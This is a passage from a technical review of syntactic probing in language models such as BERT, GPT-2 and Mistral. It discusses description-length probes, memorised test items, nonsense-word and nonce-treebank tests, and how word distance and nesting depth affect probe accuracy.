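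L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels in batch i + 1 | activations)

where t₁ is the number of labels in the first batch, K is the number of possible labels, and pᵢ is the probability given by the probe after i batches. A label to which the probe gave a probability of 0.9 costs 0.15 bits, and one to which it gave 0.01 costs 6.6. A probe that catches on early produces a short message. Random labels make for a long one, because the probe has to see each word before it can predict that word's label.

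On ELMo's word vectors, Voita and Titov's probe scored 96.3 per cent on the control task and 93.7 per cent on real parts of speech. Measured by message length, the real task was easier, at 173 kilobits against 302 for the control task. They also compared trained ELMo with a version that kept its word vectors but had random weights above them. For dependency labels, trained ELMo had an accuracy of 94.0 per cent and a message length of 74 kilobits, while the random version had 90.3 per cent and 106 kilobits. With the word vectors alone, the message length was 175 kilobits, so even random layers made the labels much easier to learn by mixing in the neighbouring words.

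### Test items that also occur in training

*Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets* (Ray Choudhury and Kalra, 2023) changes the test data, whereas the methods above change the probe or how it is scored. The paper studies 17 datasets covering 10 tasks. In each task, the probe receives activations for one or two stretches of text and has to choose a label. Two of the tasks concern dependencies, the grammatical links between words. In dependency labelling, the probe classifies the link between two words, for example as subject. In dependency prediction, it predicts whether two words are linked.

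Almost all the datasets repeat many training items in the test. Ray Choudhury and Kalra measured how far three memorisation rules would get without any activations:

- Exact memorisation: the item occurs in the training data, and the rule repeats the label it had there.
- Frequency: the rule chooses among labels according to how often they occurred in training.
- Uniform guessing: the rule picks a label at random, as a baseline.

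Exact memorisation solves 97.11 per cent of the part-of-speech items in the Penn Treebank and 62.17 per cent of its dependency-labelling items. The frequency rule, which guesses in proportion to past labels, solves 42.03 and 12.50 per cent respectively, and uniform guessing solves 52.62 and 51.81 per cent. This is strange because the frequency rule should normally do better if both rules choose among the labels an item had in training.

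Ray Choudhury and Kalra's figure of 97.11 per cent probably counts an item as solved if it had occurred with the correct label at least once, even if it had also occurred with others. They say that exact memorisation covers items with only one label, but then the most-frequent-label rule would solve all of them too, and it reached only 89.9 per cent in Zhang and Bowman's experiment on the same treebank. Under the looser count, "walk" would be solved both as a noun and as a verb, although no probe could get both right from the word alone. If so, 97.11 per cent is the share of items whose word and label had already occurred together, and a probe that only memorised words would score less.

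The filter is still useful. Removing the solved items leaves only new words and familiar words in roles they never had in training, so remembering labels no longer helps.

### Which encoders lose more

Ray Choudhury and Kalra trained probes on BERT, RoBERTa and randomly initialised copies of both, then tested them before and after removing the items that can be solved by exact memorisation. The results here are for BERT on the two treebanks, using a probe with one hidden layer. The accuracies before filtering are calculated from the relative losses they report.

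| Dataset | Solved by exact memorisation (%) | Trained, before → after (%) | Random, before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech, Penn | 97.11 | 97 → 84 | 83 → 49 |
| Parts of speech, English Web | 89.73 | 95 → 80 | 74 → 31 |
| Dependency labelling, Penn | 62.17 | 93 → 87 | 65 → 44 |
| Dependency labelling, English Web | 37.98 | 86 → 81 | 58 → 42 |
| Dependency prediction, Penn | 68.04 | 90 → 87 | 82 → 80 |
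| Dependency prediction, English Web | 42.44 | 84 → 79 | 76 → 73 |

Removing repeated items from the test set increases the trained model's lead over the random encoder from 14 points to 35 for parts of speech in the Penn Treebank, and from 28 to 43 for dependency labelling. In 11 of the 17 datasets, the random encoders lost a larger share of their accuracy than the trained ones, usually more than twice as large. The repeated items had inflated the random encoders' scores and obscured part of what the trained ones had learned. Removing such items can therefore strengthen the evidence that a model has learned something, even though its own score falls.

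However, the random BERT was already a weak baseline. It scored 83 per cent on parts of speech, below the most-frequent-label rule's 89.9 per cent and well below Zhang and Bowman's untrained LSTM. The filtered test is also small, as only about 1,600 of the 56,684 part-of-speech items in the Penn Treebank test set remain. Some of those are probably annotation mistakes, since a mistake can easily give a word a label it never had before.

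One of the 11 datasets fits the pattern only after an adjustment. The task is to decide whether two expressions refer to the same person or thing, and the answer is "no" for 78 per cent of the test items. With a linear probe, accuracy rose after filtering, but the random encoders did lose more accuracy when Ray Choudhury and Kalra balanced the two answers.

Six datasets do not fit this pattern. In four of them, exact memorisation solved only 3 to 29 per cent of items, so filtering changed little. One of the four, on relations between nouns, is still consistent with the general explanation, because hardly any of its items repeat and the random BERT already scored far below the trained one, at about 26 per cent against 65. Another, on ambiguous pronouns, offers little evidence of learning, as the linear probe scored 48 per cent on trained BERT and 50 on the random copy.

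The other two exceptions are the dependency-prediction datasets, which matter most for claims about syntax. Exact memorisation solves 68 per cent of the Penn Treebank items, yet removing them lowered the random BERT's score by only 2 points. On the remaining items, a linear probe scored 64 per cent with the trained model and 63 per cent with the random one. Ray Choudhury and Kalra could not explain the exceptions by dataset size or number of labels. Word distance is a plausible explanation, since random networks preserve word positions and filtering out repeated words does not change the distances. The linear probe also received only the average of the two words' vectors, so it could not compare them.

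Ray Choudhury and Kalra conclude that simple probes are good enough once the data are clean, and that description length may be unnecessary for large datasets. They argue that the number of bits needed to transmit a simple probe depends mainly on its number of parameters, which is the same for a trained and a random encoder. But in one version of Voita and Titov's measure, training also removes unneeded units from the probe. On ELMo's first layer, this cut the probe's two hidden layers from 1,000 units each to 55 and 35 for real parts of speech, but only to 272 and 260 for random labels. The number of bits needed to transmit a probe can therefore depend on how hard the labels are to extract. Cleaning the data and measuring description length also serve different purposes, since description length measures ease of learning on whatever data the researcher supplies, including any shortcuts in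 the data.

### Shortcuts that survive the filter

The filter removes whole items, so cues from individual words remain. Suppose the pair "the" and "cucumber" never occurs in training. The word "the" still occurs there thousands of times, nearly always as the determiner of a noun, so the probe can label the link from "the" alone. For tasks with two words, the share of repeated pairs therefore understates how much memorised words can raise a probe's score.

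The filter also does not separate grammar from what the model has learned about individual words. BERT's own training text contained most English words, including many that are missing from the probe's training data. BERT may therefore represent "cucumber" as a noun whatever the context. A random encoder has learned nothing about individual words, so the trained model would score higher on words new to the probe even if it made no use of the rest of the sentence. Comparing the trained model with word vectors such as fastText on the filtered items would show how much of its lead comes from context.

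Sentence structures can repeat even when the words do not. *Revisiting the Effects of Leakage on Dependency Parsing* (2022) describes Søgaard's finding that parsers do better on treebanks whose test trees have the same shapes as training trees. Apart from treebank size, this overlap predicted the parsers' scores better than sentence length or the length of dependency links did. A probe could also benefit from familiar tree shapes, and removing familiar words does not remove those shapes. Filtering out words also cannot add structures that a treebank lacks, such as long chains of crossing dependencies.

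Word meaning also remains a confound, because trained activations reflect it and random ones do not. A larger lead over a random encoder could therefore come from meaning as easily as from syntax.

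## Nonsense words as a test of whether probes read syntax

Researchers can test whether a probe relies on word meaning by removing the meaning from its test sentences and keeping the grammar. Noam Chomsky's 1957 example "Colourless green ideas sleep furiously" makes no sense, but English speakers can tell that "ideas" is the subject of "sleep". A probe that relies only on syntax should do as well on such sentences as on ordinary ones.

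In *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021) tested probes on invented words, and the probes' scores fell sharply. Scores fell less in later tests that used real words in meaningless combinations, probably in part because using invented words removes more than meaning.

### Invented words in the English Web Treebank

Hall Maudslay and Cotterell call their test items Jabberwocky sentences, after Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem. The invented words came from a database of 358,534 one-syllable letter strings that look like English but mean nothing. They used a subset that an earlier researcher had checked for plausibility and added regular endings such as "-s" and "-ing", which gave them 1,361 different words. Then they replaced words in the test part of the English Web Treebank with random invented words wherever they had one of the same form, such as a plural noun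 for a plural noun. They kept function words such as "the" and "of". Their list of verb forms has no past tense, so some real verbs presumably stayed too.

For instance, "The chef wants fresh herbs" might become "The drell wunks plid scoths". A reader can still guess that "drell" is the subject of "wunks". The remaining clues are word order, function words and endings. In *Schrödinger's Tree*, Kulmizev and Nivre (2021) call these coding properties because they partly encode a sentence's structure. Both sentences have the same correct tree, so any difference in score must come from the words.

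The probes were trained on 9,444 ordinary sentences and tested on both versions of another 1,398. The models were BERT-large, GPT-2-large and RoBERTa-large.

### Two probes and two metrics

One of the two probes was Hewitt and Manning's structural probe, which learns a matrix that reproduces the tree distances between words. The other, the perceptron probe, learns the same kind of matrix, but its distances only have to produce the correct tree. During training, it builds a tree from the current distances and compares it with the correct one. If the trees differ, the training step moves correctly linked words closer together and wrongly linked ones further apart.

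Hall Maudslay and Cotterell scored each probe on what it was trained to do. They used UUAS for the perceptron probe and DSpr for the structural probe. DSpr is the Spearman correlation between the true and predicted distances for all pairs of words. It compares rankings, so it is 1 if the probe orders the pairs correctly from closest to furthest, and 0 if its order is unrelated to the true one.

Most of the word pairs that count towards DSpr are not linked. A 15-word sentence, for example, has 105 pairs but only 14 links. A method can therefore get a fairly good DSpr by roughly estimating which words are far apart, even if it gets many individual links wrong.

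### Trees that ignore the words

Two of the baselines never look at the words. The path baseline links each word to the next. The majority baseline uses one fixed tree for each sentence length, built from the links that occur most often in training sentences of that length. Suppose that 100 training sentences have four words each, with links between these positions (the numbers are invented):

| Positions | 1–2 | 1–3 | 1–4 | 2–3 | 2–4 | 3–4 |
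|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences with this link | 70 | 15 | 15 | 50 | 60 | 90 |

The tree with the highest total has the links 1–2, 2–4 and 3–4, the same as the tree of "Dogs chased the cat". It gets 220 of the 300 links right (73 per cent), and the path tree gets 210 (70 per cent). Hall Maudslay and Cotterell used the path tree for sentences of more than 40 words, which are rare.

Such baselines do well partly because a short sentence has few possible undirected, unlabelled trees. Cayley's formula gives n^(n−2) possible trees for n words, which is 125 for five words. A tree drawn at random from these 125 gets 40 per cent of the links right on average, because it contains four of the ten possible links. Some trees also occur more often than others, so a well-chosen fixed tree does better than a random one.

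The number of trees matters less in longer sentences. Sentences in the English Web Treebank average about 15 words, and 15 words allow about 2 quadrillion trees. A random tree would get only 13 per cent of the links right. At this length, the baselines' scores come almost entirely from the uneven distribution, especially the many links between neighbouring words.

Directions and labels would make guessing much harder. In a five-word sentence, any of the five words can be at the top of the tree, and each of the four links can have one of 36 labels. This gives 5 × 125 × 36⁴ trees, or just over a billion.

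The other baselines use vectors that encode one word and its position but nothing about the rest of the sentence. One of them, Fast+Pos, gives the probe fastText word vectors joined to BERT's position vectors.

### How far the scores fell

Every model scored lower on the invented words. With the perceptron probe, the three models' scores fell by an average of 15.4 UUAS points. All three still scored higher than the baselines, with BERT 20.4 points above Fast+Pos.

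The results were worse with the structural probe. BERT's lead over the majority baseline fell from 0.078 DSpr on ordinary text to 0.037 on the invented words, and RoBERTa's fell from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 scored 0.580, slightly below the path baseline at 0.584. Both baselines ignore the words, so their scores don't change between the two versions of the test.

Hall Maudslay and Cotterell report that BERT's lead fell by 53 per cent. The percentage is large partly because the lead was already small. On ordinary text, BERT's probe was only 0.078 better than a method that draws the same tree for every sentence of a given length, so DSpr was a poor measure of syntax even before anyone changed the words. In GPT-2, the perceptron probe found better trees than a chain of neighbours, so GPT-2's result does not mean that no probe can beat the chain.

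The results show that the probes' scores on ordinary text came partly from the particular words, but BERT's 20.4-point lead is good evidence that much of those scores came from something else. Knowing which words usually go together doesn't help with nonsense words, so the probe must have used information from BERT that depends on the rest of the sentence.

### What else invented words remove

Hall Maudslay and Cotterell attribute the drop to the loss of meaning, but they draw no conclusion about what BERT has learned. They point out that the probes may have caused the drop. The Dutch test suite has the same problem. A fair test would also require training the probes on Jabberwocky sentences, but they did not have enough invented words to do this.

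A further difficulty with their explanation is that real words also carry grammatical information. "The drell wunks plid scoths" can also be read with "wunks" as a plural noun and "plid" as the verb, as in "The sheep dogs chase cats". Only two of the four links are the same in both trees, so a probe that produces the second tree scores 50 per cent, although that tree is also a correct analysis of the sentence. In the original sentence, anyone who knows that "wants" is a verb and "fresh" an adjective can rule out the second reading.

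GPT-2 is at a particular disadvantage because it processes text from left to right. Its activation for "wunks" cannot reflect the words that follow, which might show whether "wunks" is a noun or a verb.

The information a model has learned about individual words can help a probe a great deal. Kulmizev and Nivre describe an experiment in which Sinha and colleagues trained RoBERTa models on text with scrambled word order. A dependency probe could still recover trees from these models with considerable accuracy, and even from a baseline model whose training text consisted of resampled individual words.

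Invented words also pose a problem because the model has probably never encountered them, as Arps, Samih and colleagues (2022) note in *Probing for Constituency Structure in Neural Language Models*. They suggest that the real words they used avoid this problem. A model's tokenizer is likely to split an unknown word into several pieces, and when this happened, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell gave the probe only the vector of the first piece. The ending that marks "scoths" as a plural could then be in a piece the probe wasn't given, though BERT may pass some of that information on to the first piece.

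Much of the drop could come from a lack of training on such text. In *Jabberwocky Parsing* (2019), Kasai and Frank tested a parser on sentences from the Penn Treebank. They blanked out the content words but left the function words and gave the parser every word's correct part of speech. The share of words for which it found both the governing word and the type of link fell from 92.3 to 82.1 per cent. Another parser, trained with three quarters of the content words blanked out, scored 92.1 per cent on ordinary text and 90.7 on the blanked text.

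The blanked sentences evidently still contained nearly all the information a parser needs, but the first parser had not learned to rely on it. A probe has a harder task because it isn't given the parts of speech. Still, training on invented words might well have recovered a good part of the 15.4 points.

Models seem to use at least some of the same mechanisms for invented words as for ordinary ones. *Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models* (2025) looked for the neurons that affect how models judge whether a sentence is grammatical. The neurons for ordinary sentences overlapped significantly with those for Jabberwocky sentences, which use invented words, although the researchers had expected little overlap.

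### Training a probe on nonsense

In 2022, Arps and colleagues trained probes on nonsense sentences, which Hall Maudslay and Cotterell had been unable to do. They replaced two thirds of the words in the Penn Treebank with real words that occur elsewhere in the same grammatical context, then trained linear probes to recover each sentence's phrases. They scored the probes by F1, which combines the share of predicted phrases that are correct with the share of correct phrases that the probe finds.

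| Probe's training text | Test text | BERT | Random BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 80.4 | 51.4 |
| Nonsense | Ordinary | 74.6 | 48.0 |
| Nonsense | Nonsense | 69.6 | 44.7 |

The probe trained on nonsense scored 74.6 on ordinary text, even though nonsense gave it little chance to learn which words make sense together. BERT's lead over a randomly initialised copy was 29 points on ordinary text and 25 on nonsense, so removing the meaning lowered the trained model's score by only about 4 points more than the random copy's.

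Some of the loss must come from broken grammar, because Arps and colleagues also replaced function words. A sentence about the chairman of a Dutch publisher became "Tata Helpern s chairman plus Elsevier Ohls, a Dutch snaking group". They acknowledge that some of their altered sentences may be ungrammatical.

### Real words in five languages

Arps, Kallmeyer and colleagues (2023) tried to fix this problem in *Multilingual Nonce Dependency Treebanks*. They made nonce treebanks, whose sentences are grammatical but meaningless, from existing treebanks for Arabic, English, French, German and Russian. The English one comes from the English Web Treebank, which Hall Maudslay and Cotterell also used.

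They replaced only content words, meaning nouns, names, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. The replacement had to occur somewhere in the treebank in the same grammatical context, which they define by three things:

- its part of speech
- its link to the word that governs it
- its links to the words that it governs

"Wants" in "The chef wants fresh herbs" could therefore be replaced only by a verb that takes a subject and an object elsewhere in the treebank. Matching only the part of speech would allow sentences such as "it stays the shuttle", which Kasai and Frank cite as an example. When they swapped words this way, their parser was worse at finding direct objects than when they blanked the words out.

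Further rules help keep the word forms correct. The program changes "a" to "an" where necessary, keeps German adjective endings, and replaces French adjectives that come before the noun only with others that can go there. In one English example, it turned "Your cat will adjust quickly" into "Your health will starve inappropriateliest". The sentence structure is intact, but the malformed last word shows that the rules sometimes fail.

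Native speakers and other annotators checked samples of the sentences. They rated 78 per cent of the English sentences, 73 per cent of the German and 87 per cent of the French as grammatical, compared with 36, 10 and 0 per cent for an earlier method that ignored dependencies. The samples were small, with 39 English sentences and 30 French ones, but the differences are large.

The probe, DepProbe, uses one matrix for distances, like the structural probe, and another to predict the type of link between each word and its governing word. It builds the tree outwards from the word most likely to be at the top, so it also recovers the direction of each link. Arps and colleagues trained it on ordinary text and tested it on both versions, using mBERT and mGPT, which are multilingual relatives of BERT and GPT-2. The scores below are the percentages of words for which the probe got both the governing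 word and the type of link right. The middle column is for mBERT's input vectors, which contain no information about the rest of the sentence.

| Language | mBERT, ordinary → nonsense | Input vectors only, ordinary → nonsense | mGPT, ordinary → nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 55.5 → 47.2 | 29.9 → 24.0 | 53.4 → 39.9 |
| English | 67.9 → 63.8 | 33.7 → 30.5 | 52.2 → 45.7 |
| French | 70.4 → 66.1 | 36.9 → 33.7 | 64.0 → 57.3 |
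| German | 80.2 → 76.2 | 40.8 → 34.7 | 79.9 → 71.8 |
| Russian | 69.2 → 66.1 | 35.3 → 32.0 | 69.6 → 63.6 |

For mBERT, the score drops by 3 to 4 points in every language except Arabic. The baseline drops by about as much, so mBERT's lead over it hardly changes. The lead goes from 34.2 to 33.3 points in English and grows slightly in German and Russian. In Hall Maudslay and Cotterell's DSpr results, by contrast, the lead halved. The probe can therefore extract information beyond the individual words from mBERT nearly as well when the words make no sense together.

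The drops for mGPT were larger, between 6 and 13.5 points. Arps and colleagues think this is probably because mGPT, like GPT-2, can use only the preceding words. They also tested two English models, and scores dropped by 4.0 points for RoBERTa and 4.6 for GPT-2, so the gap between the two types of model may be smaller than it appears from the multilingual results.

### Which design isolates syntax better

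Replacing words with other real words isolates syntax better than using nonsense words, because it changes less besides the meaning. The model was trained on the words, the probe can still tell a verb from a noun, and matching words by their dependencies means that a verb that needs an object usually has one. When Arps and colleagues matched English words by part of speech but not by dependencies, mBERT's score fell to 59.2 per cent, compared with 63.8 under the stricter method. The loss more than doubled, and the additional loss has little to do with meaning.

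Subtracting the multilingual study's figure of about 4 points from Hall Maudslay and Cotterell's 15.4 doesn't show how much of a probe's score comes from side effects rather than meaning, because the two studies used different probes, metrics and model sizes. The multilingual study also replaced only 38 per cent of the English tokens (a count that includes function words and punctuation) and 59 per cent of the verbs, so a good deal of the original meaning may survive.

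The new combinations can also make sense by accident. "Talked to Craig and the Court today" became "Talked to Emily and the viewer yesterday", which largely makes sense. People can find meaning in much stranger sentences. In *Finding Sense in Nonsense with Generated Contexts*, Olsen and Padó (2026) collected human ratings of sentences from five other datasets of English meant to be meaningless or implausible. Only 45.5 per cent of the sentences counted as pure nonsense, and this fell to 24.5 per cent once the raters had read a context written by a language model. For example, "The thunderstorm runs the portrait" became almost sensible after a description of lightning that made the figures in a painting seem to move.

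Real words also tend to keep their usual grammatical roles in the nonce treebank, because the method requires each word to have occurred in the role it fills. For example, a noun that is usually a subject in ordinary text will usually be a subject there too. A probe can therefore still use what it has memorised about individual words, or the general tendency of people and animals to be subjects.

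Which test is better depends on the result. If a probe fails on invented words, the cause could be missing meaning, missing grammatical information, unfamiliar input or a lack of training on such words. Failure on well-made nonce sentences would point more clearly to missing meaning. Success on invented words is more convincing, because the probe cannot rely on memorised information about them. BERT's 20.4-point lead on Jabberwocky sentences is therefore stronger evidence of syntax than mBERT's larger lead on the nonce treebank, even though the nonce treebank is better for measuring how much a probe relies on meaning.

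Research on ordinary text also suggests that odd combinations of words are not the main source of probe errors. Diego-Simón and colleagues measured surprisal, which is high for words that a model finds improbable in their context, and compared it with the accuracy of probes on BERT-large, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B. Surprisal had little or no consistent effect, while the distance between two words and their depth in the tree had a much larger one. They infer that probes should be more accurate on nonsense than on long or deeply nested links. This inference goes somewhat beyond their data, since a surprising word in a blog post still means something, but it fits the small drops on the nonce treebanks.

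## Word distance and nesting depth as shortcuts

A probe that mostly links nearby words gets many links right, because linked words tend to be close together. Oya (2022), in *Differences of Mean Dependency Distances of English Essays*, describes this tendency as a general preference of human languages, called dependency distance minimization. Chen and Gerdes, in *The relation between dependency distance and frequency*, found that distance and frequency in an English treebank are related by a power law. If the exponent were −2, for example, there would be four times as many links between neighbours as between words two apart, and nine times as many as between words three apart.

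Even subjects, which can be far from their verbs, are usually near them. Universal Dependencies' *Treebank Statistics* gives an average distance of 2.5 words between a subject and the word that governs it in the English Web Treebank. Half of these subjects are pronouns governed by a verb, as in "she left".

The baselines for the structural probe show how well a probe can score from the closeness of words alone. The chain that links each word to the next has a UUAS of 48.9 per cent. Hewitt and Manning also replaced each word's vector with a weighted average of all the word vectors in the sentence, halving the weight at each step away from the word. A probe on these averages scored 51.7. A probe on a randomly initialised network scored 59.8, and Hewitt and Manning found that its trees were mostly the chain with simple changes.

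### What activations reveal about neighbouring words

A probe can use nearby words only if it can detect them in the activations. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020), in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, showed that this is often possible. They gave a probe the BERT-base activation of a single word and trained it to name one of the surrounding words from a vocabulary of 8,282. In the best layers, it named the next word correctly 62.3 per cent of the time and the previous word 51.2 per cent. Accuracy was 24.2 per cent for words two steps away and 14.7 per cent for words three steps away. With BERT's input vectors, which contain nothing about the rest of the sentence, accuracy was between 6 and 12 per cent at all of these positions.

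They therefore propose the context-only hypothesis, that a probe uses only the identity of the neighbouring words. For example, a probe could learn that a plural noun followed directly by a plural verb is usually its subject. The usual baselines can't rule this out. Plain word vectors contain no context, so a model could beat them just by storing the neighbouring words. Random networks do mix in information about those words, but a trained model may store it in a more useful form.

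The hypothesis also offers another explanation for why studies often find that probes for syntax work best on a model's middle layers. In BERT-base, those are also the layers from which it is easiest to identify words two or three steps away.

Two results suggest that information about neighbouring words does not fully explain probe scores. In Zhang and Bowman's experiments, trained LSTMs were worse than untrained ones at identifying neighbouring words but better at grammar. And a probe that can identify only one in seven words at a distance of three seems unlikely to find a subject seven words away, although Kunz and Kuhlmann point out that it might still recover a similar word, so their figures are conservative. Researchers can test whether a probe uses only neighbouring words, because such a probe should do well on short links and badly on long ones.

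### Training on easy examples and testing on hard ones

Kunz and Kuhlmann (2021), in *Test Harder than You Train*, split the probe's data by difficulty. They compared three setups:

| Setup | Training examples | Test examples |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | All | All |
| Control | All | Hard ones only |
| Extrapolation | Easy ones only | Hard ones only |

Accuracy could be lower in the extrapolation setup than in the standard setup simply because the test is harder. The control uses the same hard test, so any drop from the control to the extrapolation setup must come from the difference in training data. If a probe detects a general grammatical property, it should need few hard examples in training, and the drop should be small.

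The probes had one hidden layer of 64 units and used activations from BERT-base. Kunz and Kuhlmann took 1,000 training and 1,000 test sentences from the English Web Treebank and used two tasks, predicting parts of speech and dependency labelling (naming the type of link between two words). They tried several measures of difficulty:

- Sentence length: in one version, sentences of under 17 words are easy and those of over 29 are hard, following research on readability.
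- Arc length: a link is harder the further apart its two words are.
- Most frequent tag: a word is easy if it has its most frequent part of speech, and hard otherwise.
- Tag proportions: a word is harder the more rarely it has that part of speech.
- Loss: an example is harder the worse ten fully trained probes do on it.
- Speed of learning: an example is harder the less often ten probes get it right at seven points early in their training.

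Sentence length made little difference. For parts of speech, accuracy was usually only one or two points lower in the extrapolation setup than in the control, because long sentences also contain many easy words. Speed of learning produced the largest gap, but it is unclear what the easy examples lack. Splitting by loss is nearly circular, because the hard set is then whatever the probes get wrong. Kunz and Kuhlmann recommend arc length and the most frequent tag, which give clear, interpretable differences.

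For arc length, they classed links below the median length as easy and those above the 75th percentile as hard. The median was 2 and the 75th percentile was 4, so the probe trained only on links between adjacent words and was tested only on links between words more than four apart. Dependency labelling accuracy was at most 46 per cent in any layer. When they added links of length 2 to the training data, accuracy rose to at most 62 per cent. The control reached 85 per cent on the same test.

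Kunz and Kuhlmann conclude that, with this split, they have no evidence that the probe extracts useful linguistic knowledge. They add that the probe's failure does not show that the knowledge is missing, because the probe may have picked up other features in training. The control supports this caution. It scored 85 per cent using the same activations, so BERT-base does contain information that identifies the types of most long links, but the probe trained on short links did not learn to extract it.

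### Whether different types of link explain the gap

Short and long links are mostly of different types, which could explain part of the gap between 46 and 85 per cent. In the Penn Treebank, Vigneaux and colleagues measured the distance within which 90 per cent of the links of each type fall:

| Type of link | Example | 90 per cent lie within |
|---|---|---|
| Adjective and noun | fresh herbs | 2 words |
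| Determiner and noun | the chef | 3 words |
| Verb and direct object | wants herbs | 4 words |
| Subject and verb | the chef wants | 7 words |
| Words joined by "and" | herbs and spices | 13 words |
| Adverbial clause and main verb | burned because I forgot | 17 words |

The training data for a probe trained on adjacent words will therefore contain many adjectives and few adverbial clauses, while the test on long links has the opposite mix. Some types of link may be almost absent from the training data, such as the link between two nouns joined by "and", which are at least two words apart. Other types are rare at any distance. According to Universal Dependencies, the English Web Treebank has only 336 clausal subjects (as in "What she said surprised me"), compared with 19,889 ordinary subjects. The clausal subjects are on average 5.4 words from the word that governs them.

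No probe can predict a link type that is absent from its training data. Suppose that 30 per cent of long links have types that never occur between adjacent words (an invented figure). The probe trained on adjacent words would get all of these links wrong, however well it read the activations. If the control got 85 per cent of them right, they would account for 25.5 of the 39 points between the two setups. When discussing speed of learning, Kunz and Kuhlmann similarly say that a probe can't extrapolate a pattern missing from its training data, but they do not apply this to arc length.

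In the milder split, links of length 2 add new types of link, such as those in "herbs and spices" and "chased the cat", as well as greater distances. Either could have raised accuracy from 46 to 62 per cent. A better test would choose short and long links with the same mix of types, or report accuracy for each type separately.

Vigneaux and colleagues did report separate scores, though for the structural probe, which has to find the links and is not trained on their types. In all five models they tested, from BERT-base to GPT-J (6 billion parameters), the share of links that the probe found, averaged over types, fell steeply over the first few words of distance and then levelled off. For auxiliary verbs and negation, the score fell almost exactly in proportion to the logarithm of the distance. These drops occur within a single type, so a change in the mix of types can't explain them.

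For other types, distance mattered much less. Links to complement clauses, such as "he needs cookies" in "I think he needs cookies", span the widest range of distances, but the probe's score on them hardly changed with distance. The probe did worst on adverbial clauses, which are about as far from their main verbs as complement clauses are. Vigneaux and colleagues explained 74 per cent of the variation among 42 types using the average distance, its spread and the variety of the governing words. Probes did worse on types whose governing words differ more in meaning and use.

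Both distance and the mix of types therefore probably contribute to Kunz and Kuhlmann's result, in proportions that their figures do not reveal.

### Generated sentences that separate distance from depth

In ordinary text, links between distant words tend to occur in longer, more complicated sentences. To separate these factors, Diego-Simón and colleagues generated 80,000 English sentences in 2025, using three structures with one to three levels of nesting. The examples below have two levels. Adjacent words count as one word apart, and a verb's depth is the number of links between it and the top of the tree.

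| Structure | Example | Subject and verb | Words apart | Depth of verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrases | The mouse by the cat beside the fox moves | mouse – moves | 7 | 0 |
| Centre embedding | The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves | mouse – moves | 9 | 0 |
| | | cat – chases | 5 | 2 |
| | | fox – protects | 1 | 4 |
| Right branching | The cat believes that the fox expects that the mouse moves | cat – believes | 1 | 0 |
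| | | fox – expects | 1 | 1 |
| | | mouse – moves | 1 | 2 |

In right-branching sentences, depth changes while distance stays the same, and in centre-embedded sentences the deepest link is the shortest. Prepositional phrases add distance without making the main verb deeper, but they also put other nouns between the subject and the verb. Diego-Simón and colleagues therefore added simple sentences with adverbs as fillers, such as "The mouse quickly and silently moves", which increase the distance without adding a noun that the probe could misidentify as the subject.

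They trained the probes on the English Web Treebank, using activations from layer 16 of Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and BERT-large, and did not train them further on the generated sentences. The main score is the share of subject–verb links that appear in the probe's tree.

### The Polar Probe

The two probes were the structural probe and the Polar Probe. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2024) designed the Polar Probe, in *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models*, to recover the type and direction of links as well as which words are linked. Like the structural probe, it is a single matrix B and uses the squared distance between mapped activations to decide which words are linked, but it also uses the direction from one word's mapped activation to the other's.

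For example, suppose that in "The cat chases the mouse", B maps "chases" to (0, 0), "cat" to (1, 0) and "mouse" to (0, 1). Each noun is at squared distance 1 from the verb and 2 from the other noun, as the tree requires. If subjects always lie to the right of their verbs and objects above them, the probe can also identify who chases whom. The two nouns would swap places in "The mouse chases the cat", whereas the structural probe gives both sentences the same links.

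Training minimises the structural probe's loss plus λ times an angular loss, with λ set to 10. The angular loss compares pairs of links:

L_A = average of (cos(Bs, Bs′) − m)²

Here s and s′ are each the difference between the activations of two linked words, and m is 1 if the two links have the same type and 0 if not. The loss is therefore lowest when links of the same type are parallel and links of different types are perpendicular.

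On the English Web Treebank, the Polar Probe's UUAS was about the same as the structural probe's. To test the angles, the researchers compared a random pair of links of the same type with a random pair of different types. The same-type pair was closer to parallel 95 per cent of the time with the Polar Probe, 74 per cent with the structural probe and 80 per cent with the raw activations. A Polar Probe trained on a randomly initialised model scored 50 per cent, which is chance. Random networks do surprisingly well in many other probing experiments, so this is good evidence that the angles depend on something the model learned.

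The share of links with the correct type and direction was 70.2 per cent for BERT-large, 62.9 for Llama-2-7B and 60.6 for Mistral-7B. The 2024 paper also included 100 controlled sentences, such as "The book that the boy besides the car reads fascinates my teacher". When the researchers plotted the mapped words, the main-clause words were in nearly the same places with and without the nested clause. They took this as a sign that the probe reads syntax consistently at different levels of nesting. The 2025 suite tested the same idea on far more sentences, with less favourable results.

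### How distance and depth affected the probes

In the simple sentences with fillers, a distance of three words between the subject and the verb lowered accuracy by about 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. The Polar Probe's accuracy fell more slowly than the structural probe's. The researchers suggest that learning the types of links makes a probe depend less on superficial cues.

Some of this drop may come from the number of words rather than distance. A random tree of n words contains any given link with probability 2/n, which is two thirds for "The mouse moves" but only one third for "The mouse quickly and silently moves". The fillers also attach to the verb, so the probe has more links to find and more chances to make mistakes. A fairer control would include the same adverbs without separating the subject from the verb, as in "The mouse moves quickly and silently".

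To test depth, Diego-Simón and colleagues looked at the innermost subject and verb of centre-embedded sentences, such as "fox" and "protects", which are always adjacent. Accuracy fell as they added levels of nesting, about as much as it fell with distance. However, each level also adds a noun, a verb and several other words, so depth isn't the only thing that changes.

The right-branching sentences suggest that depth alone does not explain accuracy. Accuracy was higher for the first and last clauses than for the middle ones, even though the last clause is the deepest. In centre embedding, accuracy was higher for the inner links than for the outer ones, even though the inner links are deeper, because they are shorter. Distance therefore matters more than depth when the two conflict. Both also clearly affected accuracy on ordinary text from the English Web Treebank.

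### Rival nouns and ungrammatical verbs

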